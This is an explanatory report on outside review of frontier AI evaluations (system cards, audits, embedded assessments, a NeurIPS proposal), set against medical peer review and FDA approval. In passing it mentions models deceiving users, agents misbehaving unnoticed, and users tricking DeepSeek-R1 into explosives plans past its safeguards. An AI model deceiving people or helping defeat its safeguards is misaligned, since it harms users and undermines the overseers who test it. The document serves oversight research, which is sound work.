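# Expert review of AI evaluations before release, and whether it can keep up with software that changes

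## AI evaluations and the kinds of outside review

An AI evaluation is a test, or a set of tests, of what an AI model can do or tends to do. Companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, evaluate them before release for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and for behavioural faults, such as deceiving users. They publish the results themselves, usually on the day of release. In an outside review, experts who do not work for the developer check those results, or the conclusions the developer draws from them. Academic journals, drug regulators and engineers have used versions of outside review for decades. For AI it is new and mostly voluntary, though lawmakers and some developers called for more of it in 2026. It is also difficult in a way that drug review rarely is, because developers change the software during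 the review and again after the reviewers have reported.

### What an evaluation measures

Many tests for dangerous abilities resemble school examinations. In the Virology Capabilities Test, written by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, the model has to answer questions about what went wrong in laboratory procedures. Testers compare its score with those of human experts. A score well below theirs suggests that the model could not stand in for a virologist. A score above theirs is a warning, though it does not prove that a novice with the model could do the laboratory work.

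The format of such a test can change its result. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) gives an example from OpenAI ("ChemBio" is short for chemical and biological). When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, it reported that o3 and an earlier model, o1, had both scored 59 per cent on the virology test, which suggested no improvement. OpenAI had used a multiple-choice version with one right answer to each question. SecureBio recommends a harder version, which it published after OpenAI's report and in which the model must pick out every correct answer. On that version o3 scored 44 per cent and o1 scored 35 per cent, so the easier version may have reached its ceiling.

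Behavioural tests measure what a model tends to do when it could do otherwise. Some of them test honesty, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 4.6 includes assessments of it. In a simple honesty test, the tester sets up situations in which a false answer would be convenient and counts how often the model gives one. The resulting rate holds for the situations the tester thought of. Since there is no natural expert score to compare it with, the developer also has to argue for the rate it considers acceptable.

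### The system card

A system card is a developer's report on its evaluations of a released model. (Some companies call it a model card or model report.) The developer chooses most of the tests, runs them, writes up the results and decides when to publish them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 is dated 24 July 2026, the day the model was released. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra also came out on release day, 3 September. In it, OpenAI reported that Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability on the company's own scale, meaning that with the right tools and access, it can find and exploit unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Outside readers could not examine the full account of that finding until the model was released.

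Developers also edit their system cards after publication. OpenAI (2026) records in the Astra card's change log that on 22 September it revised Astra's scores on HealthBench, a test of answers to health questions, because it had misconfigured the earlier evaluations. It added an appendix about two further models the same day, and another a week later about "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra. Anthropic made smaller corrections to the Opus 4.6 card within days of publication, changing one benchmark score from 70.7 to 70.6 per cent and rewording a sentence about its own earlier commitments. Correcting errors in public is good practice, but readers who cite a system card have to specify the version.

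NTIA's *Independent Evaluations* (2024), a report from a US government agency for communications and information policy, lists the advantages of self-assessment by developers: the company has access to the relevant material, and internal methods were more mature than external ones at the time. The agency still judged self-assessment unlikely to be enough, because a company may judge itself more leniently than an outsider would.

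### The parts of a configuration

An evaluation score applies to a model together with the software and settings around it. During training, a developer saves successive versions of the model, called checkpoints. Before anyone can use a checkpoint, the developer writes standing instructions (the "system prompt") that the model receives before every conversation. The developer may also connect tools, such as web search or the ability to run code. It adds safeguards to stop or detect harmful use or behaviour. Some of these come from training the model to refuse, and others are separate filters that inspect inputs and outputs. For longer tasks, the developer builds a harness, the software that gives the model its tools, a memory and repeated attempts. The checkpoint, instructions, tools, safeguards, harness and settings together make up a configuration.

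Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, give a longer list that includes the databases the model consults, limits on how fast a customer may send requests, the thresholds at which monitoring raises an alarm, and the rules that decide which model receives a user's question. They argue that a developer can materially change the chance of misuse or failure by switching on one tool or relaxing one filter, even if the checkpoint stays the same. They call the result "configuration drift", where an evaluation of one configuration becomes a stand-in for a product that no longer matches it.

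Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a single underlying model that the company releases with two levels of safeguards. Fable is for general use, and its additional safeguards block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. A finding that Fable reliably refuses to write attack software would not carry over to Mythos. But a measurement of how well Mythos attacks computer systems is relevant to both, because it indicates what a user might get from Fable after defeating the extra safeguards. Testers should therefore remove safeguards to measure what a model can do, and leave them on to measure what customers will encounter.

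### What the published card leaves out

*STREAM (ChemBio)*, by McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), sets out what a careful reader would need to check a developer's results from the system card alone. It is a reporting standard for chemical and biological benchmarks, and the team developed it in consultation with 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. Its criteria cover the test's relevance to a real threat, its construction and scoring, the version of the model and the safeguards active during testing, the results and their uncertainty, human performance for comparison, and the developer's interpretation. The standard covers only the quality of reporting, so a developer could score well by thoroughly documenting a poor test.

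Reed and colleagues then compared three model reports from spring 2025 with the standard: OpenAI's for o3, Anthropic's for Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's for Gemini 2.5 Pro. For most of the evaluations, two analysts scored each criterion separately, the three authors settled disagreements together, and the companies had a chance to object. Only one analyst made the first assessment of the Gemini report. STREAM lists 28 criteria, but some are alternatives, so the comparison counts 23. Of these, 16 were at least partly met by one or more reports, and eight of those were fully met by one or more. No report met the other seven.

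Those totals pool the best practice of three companies, so they overstate how well each one did. On its best-documented benchmark, OpenAI met 11 of 20 applicable criteria at least in part, and Anthropic met 11 of 23. Google DeepMind never met more than 5 of 19. None of the three printed an example question, gave full details of how testers had drawn out the model's best performance, or specified what evidence would have led the company to the opposite conclusion. Google DeepMind left out human experts' scores and compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with the company's earlier models, which showed modest progress. When Reed and colleagues added the experts' scores, Gemini beat the experts on three of six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three.

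The sample is small, covers one field of risk and predates the standard, and the scorers had helped to write STREAM. It also favours the industry, because the team picked companies whose reports were among the most detailed at the time. Reed and colleagues thought reporting was improving, and their counts should not be taken to represent the cards of late 2026. The missing details about testing conditions matter most, because without them nobody outside the company can tell whether a model scored low because it lacks the ability or because the testing was inadequate.

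STREAM covers little about who ran the test and on what terms. Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025) proposed a companion document for this in *Audit Cards*. An audit card would state who the evaluators were, what they evaluated and how, what access and resources they had, who chose and paid them, and who reviewed their work. It would also state when the finding expires, for example after substantial further training, a change in system components or a new setting of use. They scored 20 reports from 2023 to 2025, by developers and outside organisations, from 0 (no information) to 2 (comprehensive). The average over all items was 0.86. Access and resources scored 0.35, and the item on selection and payment scored 0.15, so readers could learn roughly what the evaluators did but almost nothing about the terms.

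### Six kinds of outside review

In journal peer review, an editor sends a manuscript to a few specialists, who advise on whether to publish it. They normally judge the manuscript without repeating the experiments. The closest equivalent in AI is document review, in which outside experts check a developer's written evidence and argument. Most often they review a risk report, in which the developer argues that the risk from its models is acceptably low. The reviewers may see more than the public does. For example, Anthropic gave METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, an uncut version of one such report.

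In independent testing, outsiders run their own tests on a model, usually through the same kind of interface that customers use. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the developers' industry body, sees such assessments as a way to confirm safety claims, apply independent methods and supply expertise that a company lacks. Testers do not always need the developer's consent. METR lists 15 reports of tests since 2023 on the web page that contains its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, and marks 12 as partnerships with the developer. The other three cover Chinese models from DeepSeek or Qwen and had no company involvement. METR takes no payment for this work, though companies have given it access and free use of their models.

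Writers on AI use the word "audit" loosely, sometimes for any formal evaluation. Brundage and colleagues use it to mean a systematic, evidence-based examination of an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims by a qualified party. In frontier AI auditing, as they define it, outsiders get secure and extensive access to confidential information, rigorously check whether what a developer claims about safety and security is true, and judge its systems and practices by the standards that apply to them. They grade audits by how much the auditor takes on trust. At the lowest of four levels, a team spends weeks or a few months on one system with limited internal information. At the second, it spends months, reads internal documents and interviews staff. The two highest levels would have to rule out deliberate deception by the company, which they considered not yet feasible in January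 2026. They count an early METR document review among the first audits at the lowest level, so a document review can also be an audit.

An embedded assessment takes place inside the company. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes evaluators who have employee-like access to internal systems, staff and documents, and who typically work in the developer's offices. The first such assessment, at Anthropic in March 2026, lasted three weeks. Embedded evaluators can examine things that no customer interface exposes, such as whether the company would notice one of its own AI agents misbehaving. An embedded assessment can also be an audit, because "audit" refers to what the experts judge against, not where they work.

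Unlike the other kinds of review, regulatory approval has legal force, because a public authority decides whether a product may go on sale. Government involvement alone is not approval. The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation have tested models before release and found problems that developers then fixed, but they acted as testers and did not decide whether the models could be released.

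| Kind of review | Who reviews | What they see | When they report | What follows from a bad finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Journal peer review | Specialists whom an editor picks | The manuscript, sometimes the data | Before publication | Revision or rejection; the author may try another journal |
| Document review | Outside experts, usually at the developer's invitation | The risk report, ideally uncut, and answers to questions | Before or after release | Criticism, often public; the developer decides what to do |
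| Independent testing | Outside testers, private or governmental | The model, usually through an interface | Before or after release | The developer may fix the fault, and usually has no duty to wait |
| Audit | Qualified outsiders who apply a standard | Systems, records and staff, to a depth that varies | At intervals or after major events | An adverse conclusion, with whatever penalty a law or contract attaches |
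| Embedded assessment | Outsiders who work inside the developer | Internal systems, staff and documents | During the work or at its end | Escalation to senior staff or the board, if the terms provide for it |
| Regulatory approval | A public authority and its advisers | What the law obliges the applicant to submit | Before sale, often within a fixed time (the review clock) | No permission to sell |

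For AI, the last column matters more than the differences in method. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, observe that outside evaluators are typically able to work when a frontier company opts in or pays, and that the company controls the terms either way. An evaluator with excellent access may still be unable to delay a release. Laws have begun to change the terms. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that Illinois will require large frontier developers to commission independent audits from 2028 and publish summaries of them.

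### Two hard cases

In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models. Each company was an outsider to the other, had the necessary expertise and ran its own tests, so the exercise counts as independent testing. It would not qualify as an audit for Brundage and colleagues, who require auditors to be free of commercial influence. Each company could be too harsh, because it gains when its rival looks careless, or too lenient, because the rival will be writing about its model in return. The results can still be useful, particularly where others can repeat them, provided that readers know who ran the tests and under what agreement, which an audit card would record.

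The other case is an expert who reads only a redacted report, from which the developer has removed sensitive passages. Developers have fair reasons to redact, since details of a biological test could help an attacker. The expert can still find gaps in the remaining argument, but cannot judge whether a removed passage supports or undermines the conclusion, and has no right to ask about it. This is informed commentary, which becomes document review when the developer supplies the missing evidence, or enough of it for the reviewer to say whether the redactions matter. METR (2025) had both versions of an Anthropic risk report, so it could compare them, and it found the redactions justified on balance.

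McCaslin and colleagues include the same idea in STREAM. When a detail is too sensitive to publish, they recommend that the developer show it to an independent third party, such as a government AI institute, and print that party's statement in the model report. The public then has to trust the third party about the undisclosed detail, so it needs to know exactly what that party saw.

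## Peer review before publication in journals

AI researchers know journal peer review better than any other kind of outside review because most of them go through it with their own papers. Medicine is the best field for studying how well it works, because medical journals have run experiments on their own referees and the field has added rules to catch what referees miss.

### From submission to publication

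Researchers submit a medical paper to a journal, usually with a reporting checklist and a declaration of competing interests. For a clinical trial, they often include the protocol, the plan they wrote beforehand. An editor reads each manuscript first and rejects many immediately because the topic does not suit the journal or the study has an obvious flaw. The editor sends the rest to two or more referees, and sometimes to a statistician. The referees are usually unpaid and have a few weeks to write a report. The editor then decides whether to publish the paper.

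Journals accept few papers unchanged. The editor normally either rejects the manuscript or invites the authors to revise it and answer each comment in a letter. The referees may read the new version, and further rounds can follow. No law sets a deadline, so authors cannot know at submission how long the review will take. After acceptance, many journals send the paper to reporters a few days early under an embargo, which bars them from publishing a story before a set time. Reporters can use those days to consult other experts, but by then the journal has already accepted the paper.

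*A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials* lists questions for referees, including whether chance decided which patients received the treatment, whether staff could have foreseen the next assignment, whether the groups were similar at the start, and how many patients dropped out. A referee has to answer from the written description and rarely sees the raw data. The description is enough to judge whether the method would support the conclusion, but not whether the researchers followed that method or reported every outcome they measured. The overview *Peer Review* calls the process inept at identifying fraud and gives the example of Hwang Woo-Suk, whose two fraudulent papers on stem cells passed review at the journal *Science*.

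Referees improve papers. *Influence of peer review on the reporting of primary outcome(s)* describes an earlier study of trial reports in which referees asked for few changes, most of which the authors considered helpful, such as a clearer main outcome or a more modest conclusion. That earlier study also found that referees missed more reporting omissions than they detected.

### How many errors referees find

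The *BMJ*, a general medical journal, has measured how well reviewers find errors by planting some in papers. In *Effect on the quality of peer-review of blinding reviewers*, Godlee and colleagues (1998) inserted eight weaknesses into a paper the journal had accepted and sent it to 420 reviewers, of whom 221 responded. The median reviewer spotted two of the eight, nobody spotted more than five, and 16 per cent spotted none. The researchers hid the authors' names from some reviewers and asked some to sign their reports, but neither measure improved detection.

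*What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) reports a larger experiment, in which 607 *BMJ* reviewers were randomly assigned to one of two kinds of short training or to none. The reviewers received three papers describing randomised trials, each with nine major and five minor errors added. Between 418 and 522 people reviewed each paper. On average, they found 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, before any training, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third. They most often found biased randomisation, a fault in assigning patients to treatments that can invalidate a trial, but fewer than 40 per cent of the reviewers who did not recommend rejection noticed it.

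Training made little difference in that experiment, and later results have been similar. Cochrane, which reviews medical evidence, found ten studies of reviewer training and concluded that the training may slightly improve the detection of errors. Emails reminding reviewers to check the items on a reporting checklist probably have little or no effect on how complete the published papers are.

These averages are for single referees, and a journal normally uses several. If three referees, working independently, each had a 30 per cent chance of catching any error, together they would catch about 66 per cent (1 − 0.7³). The real figure is probably lower, because referees tend to notice the same conspicuous faults. A document review of an AI developer's risk report is similar, since the reviewers also work mainly from text that the developer wrote. Such a review is therefore likely to miss some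 major errors, particularly if only one or two people do it.

AI models might add cheap extra referees, but the evidence on their quality is mixed. Hamroun (2026), in *Major Revision, Minor Accountability*, gave four language models 200 articles that leading journals had published that year. One model recommended major revision or rejection for 17.5 per cent of them, and another did so for all of them. When Hamroun planted a single flaw in each manuscript, detection rates ranged from 17.0 to 60.5 per cent across the models. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, report that AI reviews beat those of well-paid human experts on every measure they could construct. Both findings could be right, because Hamroun tested the models against known answers, while King and Worthington compared them with people, who also miss most planted errors.

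### Trials that referees never see

A referee can only review a paper that somebody submits. Drug companies have to send the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) their trial results, including the disappointing ones, when they apply to sell a drug. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Erick Turner and colleagues, 2008) compared the agency's files on 74 trials of 12 approved antidepressants with the journal literature, and found no matching article for 23 of the trials. The FDA had judged 51 per cent of the 74 trials positive, but in the journals 94 per cent appeared positive. Most of the unsuccessful trials were either unpublished or presented as successes.

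The gap made the drugs look more effective than they were. According to *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials*, which reused Turner's data, all 12 drugs looked weaker in the FDA files than in the journals. The difference ranged from 10 per cent for fluoxetine to 41 per cent for nefazodone. Better refereeing could have corrected some misleading articles but could not have recovered the missing trials.

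In response, the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, a group of leading journals, decided that from 2005 its members would publish a new trial only if the researchers had entered it in a public register before enrolling the first patient. The entry names the treatment, the planned number of patients and the main outcome. Outsiders can therefore know that a trial took place even if its results are never published. If the paper reports a different main outcome, anyone can discover the switch, but only by comparing the paper with the entry.

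Registering a trial does not by itself make anyone publish the results. The US Congress addressed this in the Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of 2007, which covers most trials of drugs and devices after the earliest stage of testing. The sponsor or lead researcher must post summary results on the public register ClinicalTrials.gov, normally within a year of the primary completion date, when the last measurement of the main outcome is collected. The law allows delays in some cases, for example while a product is awaiting its first approval. The deadline applies even if the result is unfavourable, peer review is slow, or no journal ever accepts a paper.

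### Reviewing the method before the results exist

Registered Reports go further by starting review before the authors collect any data. The authors submit their question, method and analysis plan, which referees review and may ask them to change. If the editor approves the plan, the journal commits to publishing the study whatever the result, provided the authors follow the plan. The referees check this once the study is finished.

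Anne Scheel and colleagues (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, compared 71 Registered Reports in psychology with a random sample of 152 ordinary papers. In 96 per cent of the ordinary papers and 44 per cent of the Registered Reports, the results supported the first hypothesis tested.

The comparison was observational, so part of the gap may come from the kinds of study that authors choose to submit as Registered Reports. Many Registered Reports were attempts to repeat earlier findings, some of them doubtful. *Preregistration in practice* describes two other comparisons in psychology, which pooled Registered Reports with studies whose authors had only registered their plans. Both found smaller gaps, with 64 against 79 per cent positive in one and 48 against 66 per cent in the other. All three gaps run in the same direction, and a positive rate of 96 per cent is hard to explain unless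 ordinary journals and authors select for positive results.

The early review does not seem to produce worse papers. *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability* describes a study in which 353 researchers compared 29 Registered Reports with 57 ordinary papers on similar topics. The Registered Reports scored at least as high on all 19 criteria, and much higher on the rigour of their methods and analysis.

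Registered Reports could be applied to AI evaluations. Before anyone knows the results, referees and the developer could agree on the test, the effort testers will make to draw out the model's abilities, and the score that would count as dangerous. None of the three model reports that Reed and colleagues compared gave such a threshold. Early review would also save time before a release, since referees could do much of their work while the model was still in training.

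### The review of DeepSeek-R1

The Chinese company DeepSeek released its language model R1 in January 2025. R1 works through mathematics and programming problems in many written steps. The company trained it largely by reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts at a problem and receives a reward for correct answers. It published R1's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, so anyone could download and run it. Two days after the release, DeepSeek posted an unreviewed paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), and then submitted a manuscript to *Nature*.

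| Date in 2025 | Event | Days since release |
|---|---|---|
| 20 January | DeepSeek releases R1 | 0 |
| 22 January | DeepSeek posts the unreviewed paper | 2 |
| 14 February | *Nature* receives the manuscript | 25 |
| 28 May | DeepSeek releases an updated model, R1-0528 | 128 |
| 17 July | *Nature* accepts the paper | 178 |
| 21 August | DeepSeek releases V3.1 and moves its own services to it | 213 |
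| 17 September | *Nature* publishes the paper | 240 |

*Nature* used eight referees for DeepSeek's paper on its R1 model, far more than a journal usually consults. They could also obtain the model and try it, which referees of a drug trial cannot do with the drug. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reports that in response to their comments, DeepSeek toned down language that made the model sound human and clarified technical details, including the kinds of training data and the model's safety. In the supplementary material, DeepSeek also disclosed for the first time that training R1 had cost about $294,000, in addition to about $6 million for the model DeepSeek built it on.

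In the peer-reviewed paper *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that users can trick R1 into producing dangerous content, such as plans for making explosives, and that further training by others could weaken its protections. They judge the model's own safety to be moderate, comparable with a May 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, and say that safety improves when R1 runs with a separate risk control system. But R1's weights are public, so anyone who downloads the model can run it without such a system.

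The authors did not accept every point. The published paper still uses "aha moment" for a passage in which the model interrupts its own solution. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University and one of the referees, objected to this description in Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models*. DeepSeek rewarded R1-Zero, the experimental model that produced the passage, for correct final answers, so it also rewarded any dead ends on the way to them. Kambhampati doubts that the written steps show how the model reached its answer. A high score on a fixed set of problems does not show this either, because the model may have seen the answers during training.

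The referees had to take some answers on trust. Media reports had suggested that DeepSeek trained R1 on the outputs of OpenAI's models. DeepSeek told the referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from those models, though its base model was trained on web pages that might contain AI-generated text. Lewis Tunstall, a referee who works at the AI company Hugging Face, told Scientific American that he could not be completely sure the denial was true, but he found it plausible because other laboratories had achieved strong results with similar methods. Those results are better evidence than DeepSeek's assurance alone, but they show only that DeepSeek did not need to copy. The referees could not have ruled out copying without examining the training data, which DeepSeek did not publish.

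Readers can follow these exchanges because *Nature* published the referees' reports with the paper. The journal made this automatic for papers submitted from 16 June 2025 (Nature, 2025). DeepSeek submitted in February, when authors could still keep the reports private.

On the day the R1 paper was published, *Nature* argued for reviewing more models in an editorial, "Bring us your LLMs" (large language models). The editors wrote that none of the most widely used models had been through independent peer review at a journal, and that developers can choose benchmarks that flatter their products. Referees can make developers answer questions without requiring them to reveal company secrets. In the editors' examples from the R1 review, referees asked for more information on safety and raised a concern that test questions had leaked into the training data. DeepSeek responded to the concern about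 leaked questions with results on newer tests. A journal has an interest in recommending journal review, but these examples support the argument because the paper improved in ways that readers can check.

A review in the journal *Discover Artificial Intelligence* was more critical. Its author summarises the objections in *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper*. The supplementary material gives the amount of mathematics and code in the training data, but not where the data came from, how DeepSeek collected it, or whether it raises bias or copyright problems. The safety tests were thorough but static, whereas real attackers adapt. DeepSeek's paper also does not discuss who is responsible when the model produces something harmful.

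The objection about data is the strongest. Guo and colleagues released only samples of it, so nobody outside the company can repeat the full training or search the data for test questions. The point about static tests needs qualifying, because Guo and colleagues did test R1 against known tricks for defeating safeguards, though a fixed set of tricks is easier to resist than a persistent attacker. Responsibility for harm is a legal question that a referee could reasonably leave to others.

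*Nature* could not have prevented any harm from R1's release, because DeepSeek released the model before the journal had a manuscript. The journal accepted the paper five months after receiving it and published it two months later. By then DeepSeek's services ran V3.1, which the referees had not reviewed. The paper was still useful to people who ran the original R1, whose weights Hugging Face users had downloaded 10.9 million times by the day of publication. When a company keeps its weights private, customers cannot continue running a model after the company withdraws it.

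### A proposal for safety claims at NeurIPS

Most papers on machine learning appear at conferences, which review submissions much as journals do. In *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) call for NeurIPS, one of the largest conferences, to set special rules for papers about the safety of frontier models. They argue that the most consequential claims in AI safety are often the hardest for outsiders to reproduce. A claim that a model is safe to release may come with only a summary, without the code and public test set that usually accompany a paper on image recognition.

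The proposed rules would apply when a paper argues that a model is safe enough, below a danger threshold or adequately protected. A benchmark score alone would not bring a paper under the rules unless the benchmark tested for certain dangerous abilities, such as helping with weapons or attacking computer systems without human direction. Authors would list each safety claim and choose one of three levels of disclosure for it. By default, they would publish the questions, code, scoring rules and model version. If publication would be dangerous, they could show the material to a confidential panel, which would publish a statement on whether the evidence was adequate. If that was also impossible, the claim could stay in the paper as background but could not support a conclusion that the model is safe to release.

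Vishwarupe and colleagues illustrate this with an invented paper that makes three claims about an invented model. The first is that the model stays below a danger threshold on 2,400 test questions about weapons of mass destruction, and a panel would examine those questions in private. The second is that the model's refusal rate on a public test rose from 71 to 94 per cent, which anyone could check. The third, that 90 days of monitoring found no increase in incidents, could serve only as context.

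Each claim would also need a scope statement that identifies the checkpoint, the test setting, the components that were running and the remaining uncertainty. In the invented example, the authors tested a release candidate with its safeguards off and without an agent harness. A reader would know from this statement that the result does not cover the same model once it has tools and can attempt a task repeatedly.

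NeurIPS would start with a checklist and the scope statements. In the second year it would try the confidential panel on at most five papers. The panel's five to seven members would be independent academics and staff of government AI institutes, and they would have to withdraw if they had worked with the authors in the previous five years. In the third year each accepted paper would carry a label for its level of disclosure, and NeurIPS could reject authors who had claimed secrecy in bad faith. The checklist and scope statements would take little work, but the *BMJ* experiments suggest that they would catch few errors by themselves. Reviewers would mostly check that the statements are present and coherent, so a poor test could pass, as it could under STREAM.

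The strongest objection is that developers can avoid the rules by publishing elsewhere. Vishwarupe and colleagues reply that companies submit their most important technical work to NeurIPS because peer review gives it a legitimacy that their own websites cannot. They add that a company's refusal to show its evidence even in confidence is informative. This is convincing for research papers on making models safer, but much less so for the claims that accompany a release. OpenAI did not need a conference's approval to publish its finding about Astra's cybersecurity capability. NeurIPS is also too slow for such claims. In 2025 it took submissions in May and announced its decisions in September. The claim list and the scope statement would be just as useful in a system card, but they will appear there only if the developer chooses to include them or a law or contract requires it to.

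## Expert review before drugs and medical devices are approved

The referees of the DeepSeek-R1 paper could ask questions, but they had no say over whether people used the model. A company may not market a new drug in the United States until the FDA approves it, and that power lets the agency see far more evidence than a journal referee does. The agency also works to published deadlines, and researchers have studied how they affect its decisions.

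### From filing to decision at the FDA

Suppose a company applies on 1 January to sell a drug with a new active ingredient. FDA staff will usually know the drug already, because they reviewed the plans for its trials. The company may also have asked for a special protocol assessment, in which the agency comments, normally within 45 days, on the design and analysis of a major trial before it starts. This resembles the first stage of a Registered Report, except that the FDA does not commit to approving the drug.

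The FDA has 60 days to check whether an application is complete enough to review, and it can refuse to file one that is not. A complete application goes to a team of physicians, statisticians, pharmacologists, toxicologists and chemists. The company supplies its trial results and, for the main trials, records on individual patients, so the statisticians can rerun the company's analyses and try others. Inspectors may visit the clinics that ran the trials and the factories that will make the drug. The agency rarely runs its own trials, so it depends on the company's experiments, but it can check much more than an expert who reads an AI developer's risk report.

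The deadlines come mainly from commitments that the agency makes in return for fees from drug companies. The FDA aims to act on 90 per cent of standard applications for new active ingredients within 10 months of the 60-day filing date. For priority reviews the limit is six months, as RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, reports. Priority review is for drugs that treat a serious condition and would be a significant improvement on existing treatments. The company in the example would expect an answer around the end of December under standard review and around the start of September under priority review. (The statute itself gives the agency 180 days from filing, but lets the agency and the company agree on longer.)

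The FDA may take three more months if the company submits a major amendment during the review, such as the results of another trial, according to Citeline's *User Fee Goal Dates*. The drug stays the same during the review because the application specifies its ingredients, dose and manufacturing process, and a company that changed any of these would have to tell the reviewers. Outside testers of an AI model often have neither extra time nor a fixed product, since the developer may replace the checkpoint during their work and still release the model on the planned day.

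The FDA either approves the drug or sends a complete response letter, which lists the reasons for not approving it in its current form. The company can fix the problems and resubmit. The agency then aims to answer within two months if the new material is minor and within six if it is substantial. If the FDA misses a deadline, the drug still cannot go on sale until the agency approves it. The FDA usually meets its deadlines. It met all ten of its review goals for applications received in the 2024 financial year, and it was meeting eight of ten for 2025 when that year ended, with many reviews still open.

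### Advisory committees

The FDA asks a committee of outside experts for advice on some drugs before deciding whether to approve them. Under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, the agency must either refer a drug with a new active ingredient to a committee or explain in its approval letter why it did not. This lets the agency largely choose which drugs a committee reviews. It tends to pick drugs that raise difficult questions, for example because a trial had an unusual design or because the drug has a small benefit and serious side effects.

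The FDA announces a meeting at least 15 days ahead. The company and the FDA's staff each write a briefing document, and the agency publishes both at least two business days before the meeting. At the meeting, which is normally public, the two sides present their cases, members question them, and patients and other outsiders have at least an hour to speak. The members then vote on questions the FDA has written. Two days is very little time for an outside expert to read several hundred pages, but readers of a system card get no time before a release.

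The briefing documents can reveal disagreements inside the agency. In November 2020 a committee considered aducanumab, Biogen's drug for Alzheimer's disease, after one large trial had succeeded and another had failed. The briefing documents included a favourable clinical assessment and a critical one by the FDA's own statistician. Ten of the eleven members voted that the successful trial could not serve as the main evidence of effectiveness, and the other was uncertain. The FDA approved the drug seven months later on different grounds, because it reduced a protein in the brain and the agency thought this reduction was likely to predict a benefit. It could do this because committee votes are only advice, but the public record allowed critics to challenge the decision in detail.

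Members must declare their financial interests before each meeting. Federal criminal law bars a member from advising on a matter that could affect those interests unless the FDA grants a waiver, for example because it needs that person's expertise. The agency must publish the waiver, normally at least 15 days before the meeting, with the type and size of the interest and the reason for the waiver. These rules cover members' own finances better than their other ties. *Patient and Consumer Reps on FDA Advisory Committees Frequently Tied to Pharma-Funded Groups* (Millman, 2026) describes a study of the members who represent patients and consumers. RAPS reports that at some meetings more than half of these representatives had connections to organisations with active ties to industry.

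In *Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions*, Zhang, Schwartz and Ross (2019) measured how often the FDA departs from its advisory committees' advice. They examined all 376 meetings from 2008 to 2015 at which a committee voted, most of them about drugs and some about devices or safety measures. The FDA's final action differed from the recommendation in 22 per cent of cases, and in those cases the FDA was usually the more cautious of the two about approving a product. The FDA was less likely to overrule a united committee, according to Fierce Biotech's *FDA goes against AdComm votes 22% of the time, study finds* ("AdComm" is short for "advisory committee"). BioWorld reports that members' conflicts of interest, press attention and unmet medical need did not predict disagreement.

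A later study found that the agency usually followed votes in favour of a drug but was less consistent after votes against (Craven, 2023, *FDA follows most adcomm recommendations, study says*). The earlier study gave a different picture of the disagreements, perhaps because the two cover different years and different kinds of decision. Neither can establish who was right when the agency and its advisers disagreed. To find out, researchers would have to follow the products for years afterwards.

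### Fewer meetings in 2025 and 2026

The FDA held seven advisory committee meetings on drugs in 2025, against an average of 12 a year from 2021 to 2024. BioSpace's *FDA Went Against Adcomm Votes More, Held Fewer Meetings in 2025* takes these figures from the investment bank Jefferies. The agency went against three of the seven committee votes, approving two drugs that committees had opposed and rejecting one that a committee had supported. Jefferies put the rate of disagreement for 2020 to 2024 at 16 per cent. Seven votes are too few to show that the rate has changed, because if it were still 16 per cent, three or more disagreements in seven votes would occur about 9 per cent of the time.

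The fall in the number of meetings is better established. In September 2025 George Tidmarsh, who then ran the FDA's drug centre, said he was considering an end to meetings on individual drugs because he thought they duplicated the staff's work and took a lot of effort on both sides. He later appeared to retreat from this and resigned in November. But Manalac (2026) reports in *FDA’s end to 9-month adcomm drought a 'narrow restart'* that the agency held no meeting on a drug application between July 2025 and 30 April 2026. On 30 April one committee considered two cancer drugs from AstraZeneca, voting 6–3 against camizestrant and 7–1 in favour of a new use for Truqap.

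Consultants interviewed by BioSpace blamed leadership changes, staff shortages and stricter limits on experts with industry ties. In April 2025 Marty Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, restricted drug company employees from serving on its committees. On 30 September 2026 the FDA (2026) began a national campaign to recruit more committee members. Rules against conflicts of interest can leave a committee short of experts. AI has the same problem, because many of the people best able to evaluate a frontier model work for a developer or used to.

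Tidmarsh's complaint about duplication has some merit, since the staff have already studied the application in more depth than a committee can in a day. But a committee meeting also lets outsiders see the staff's reasoning while there is still time to influence the decision. Without a meeting, outsiders first see that reasoning after the drug has been approved.

### European reviews of drugs

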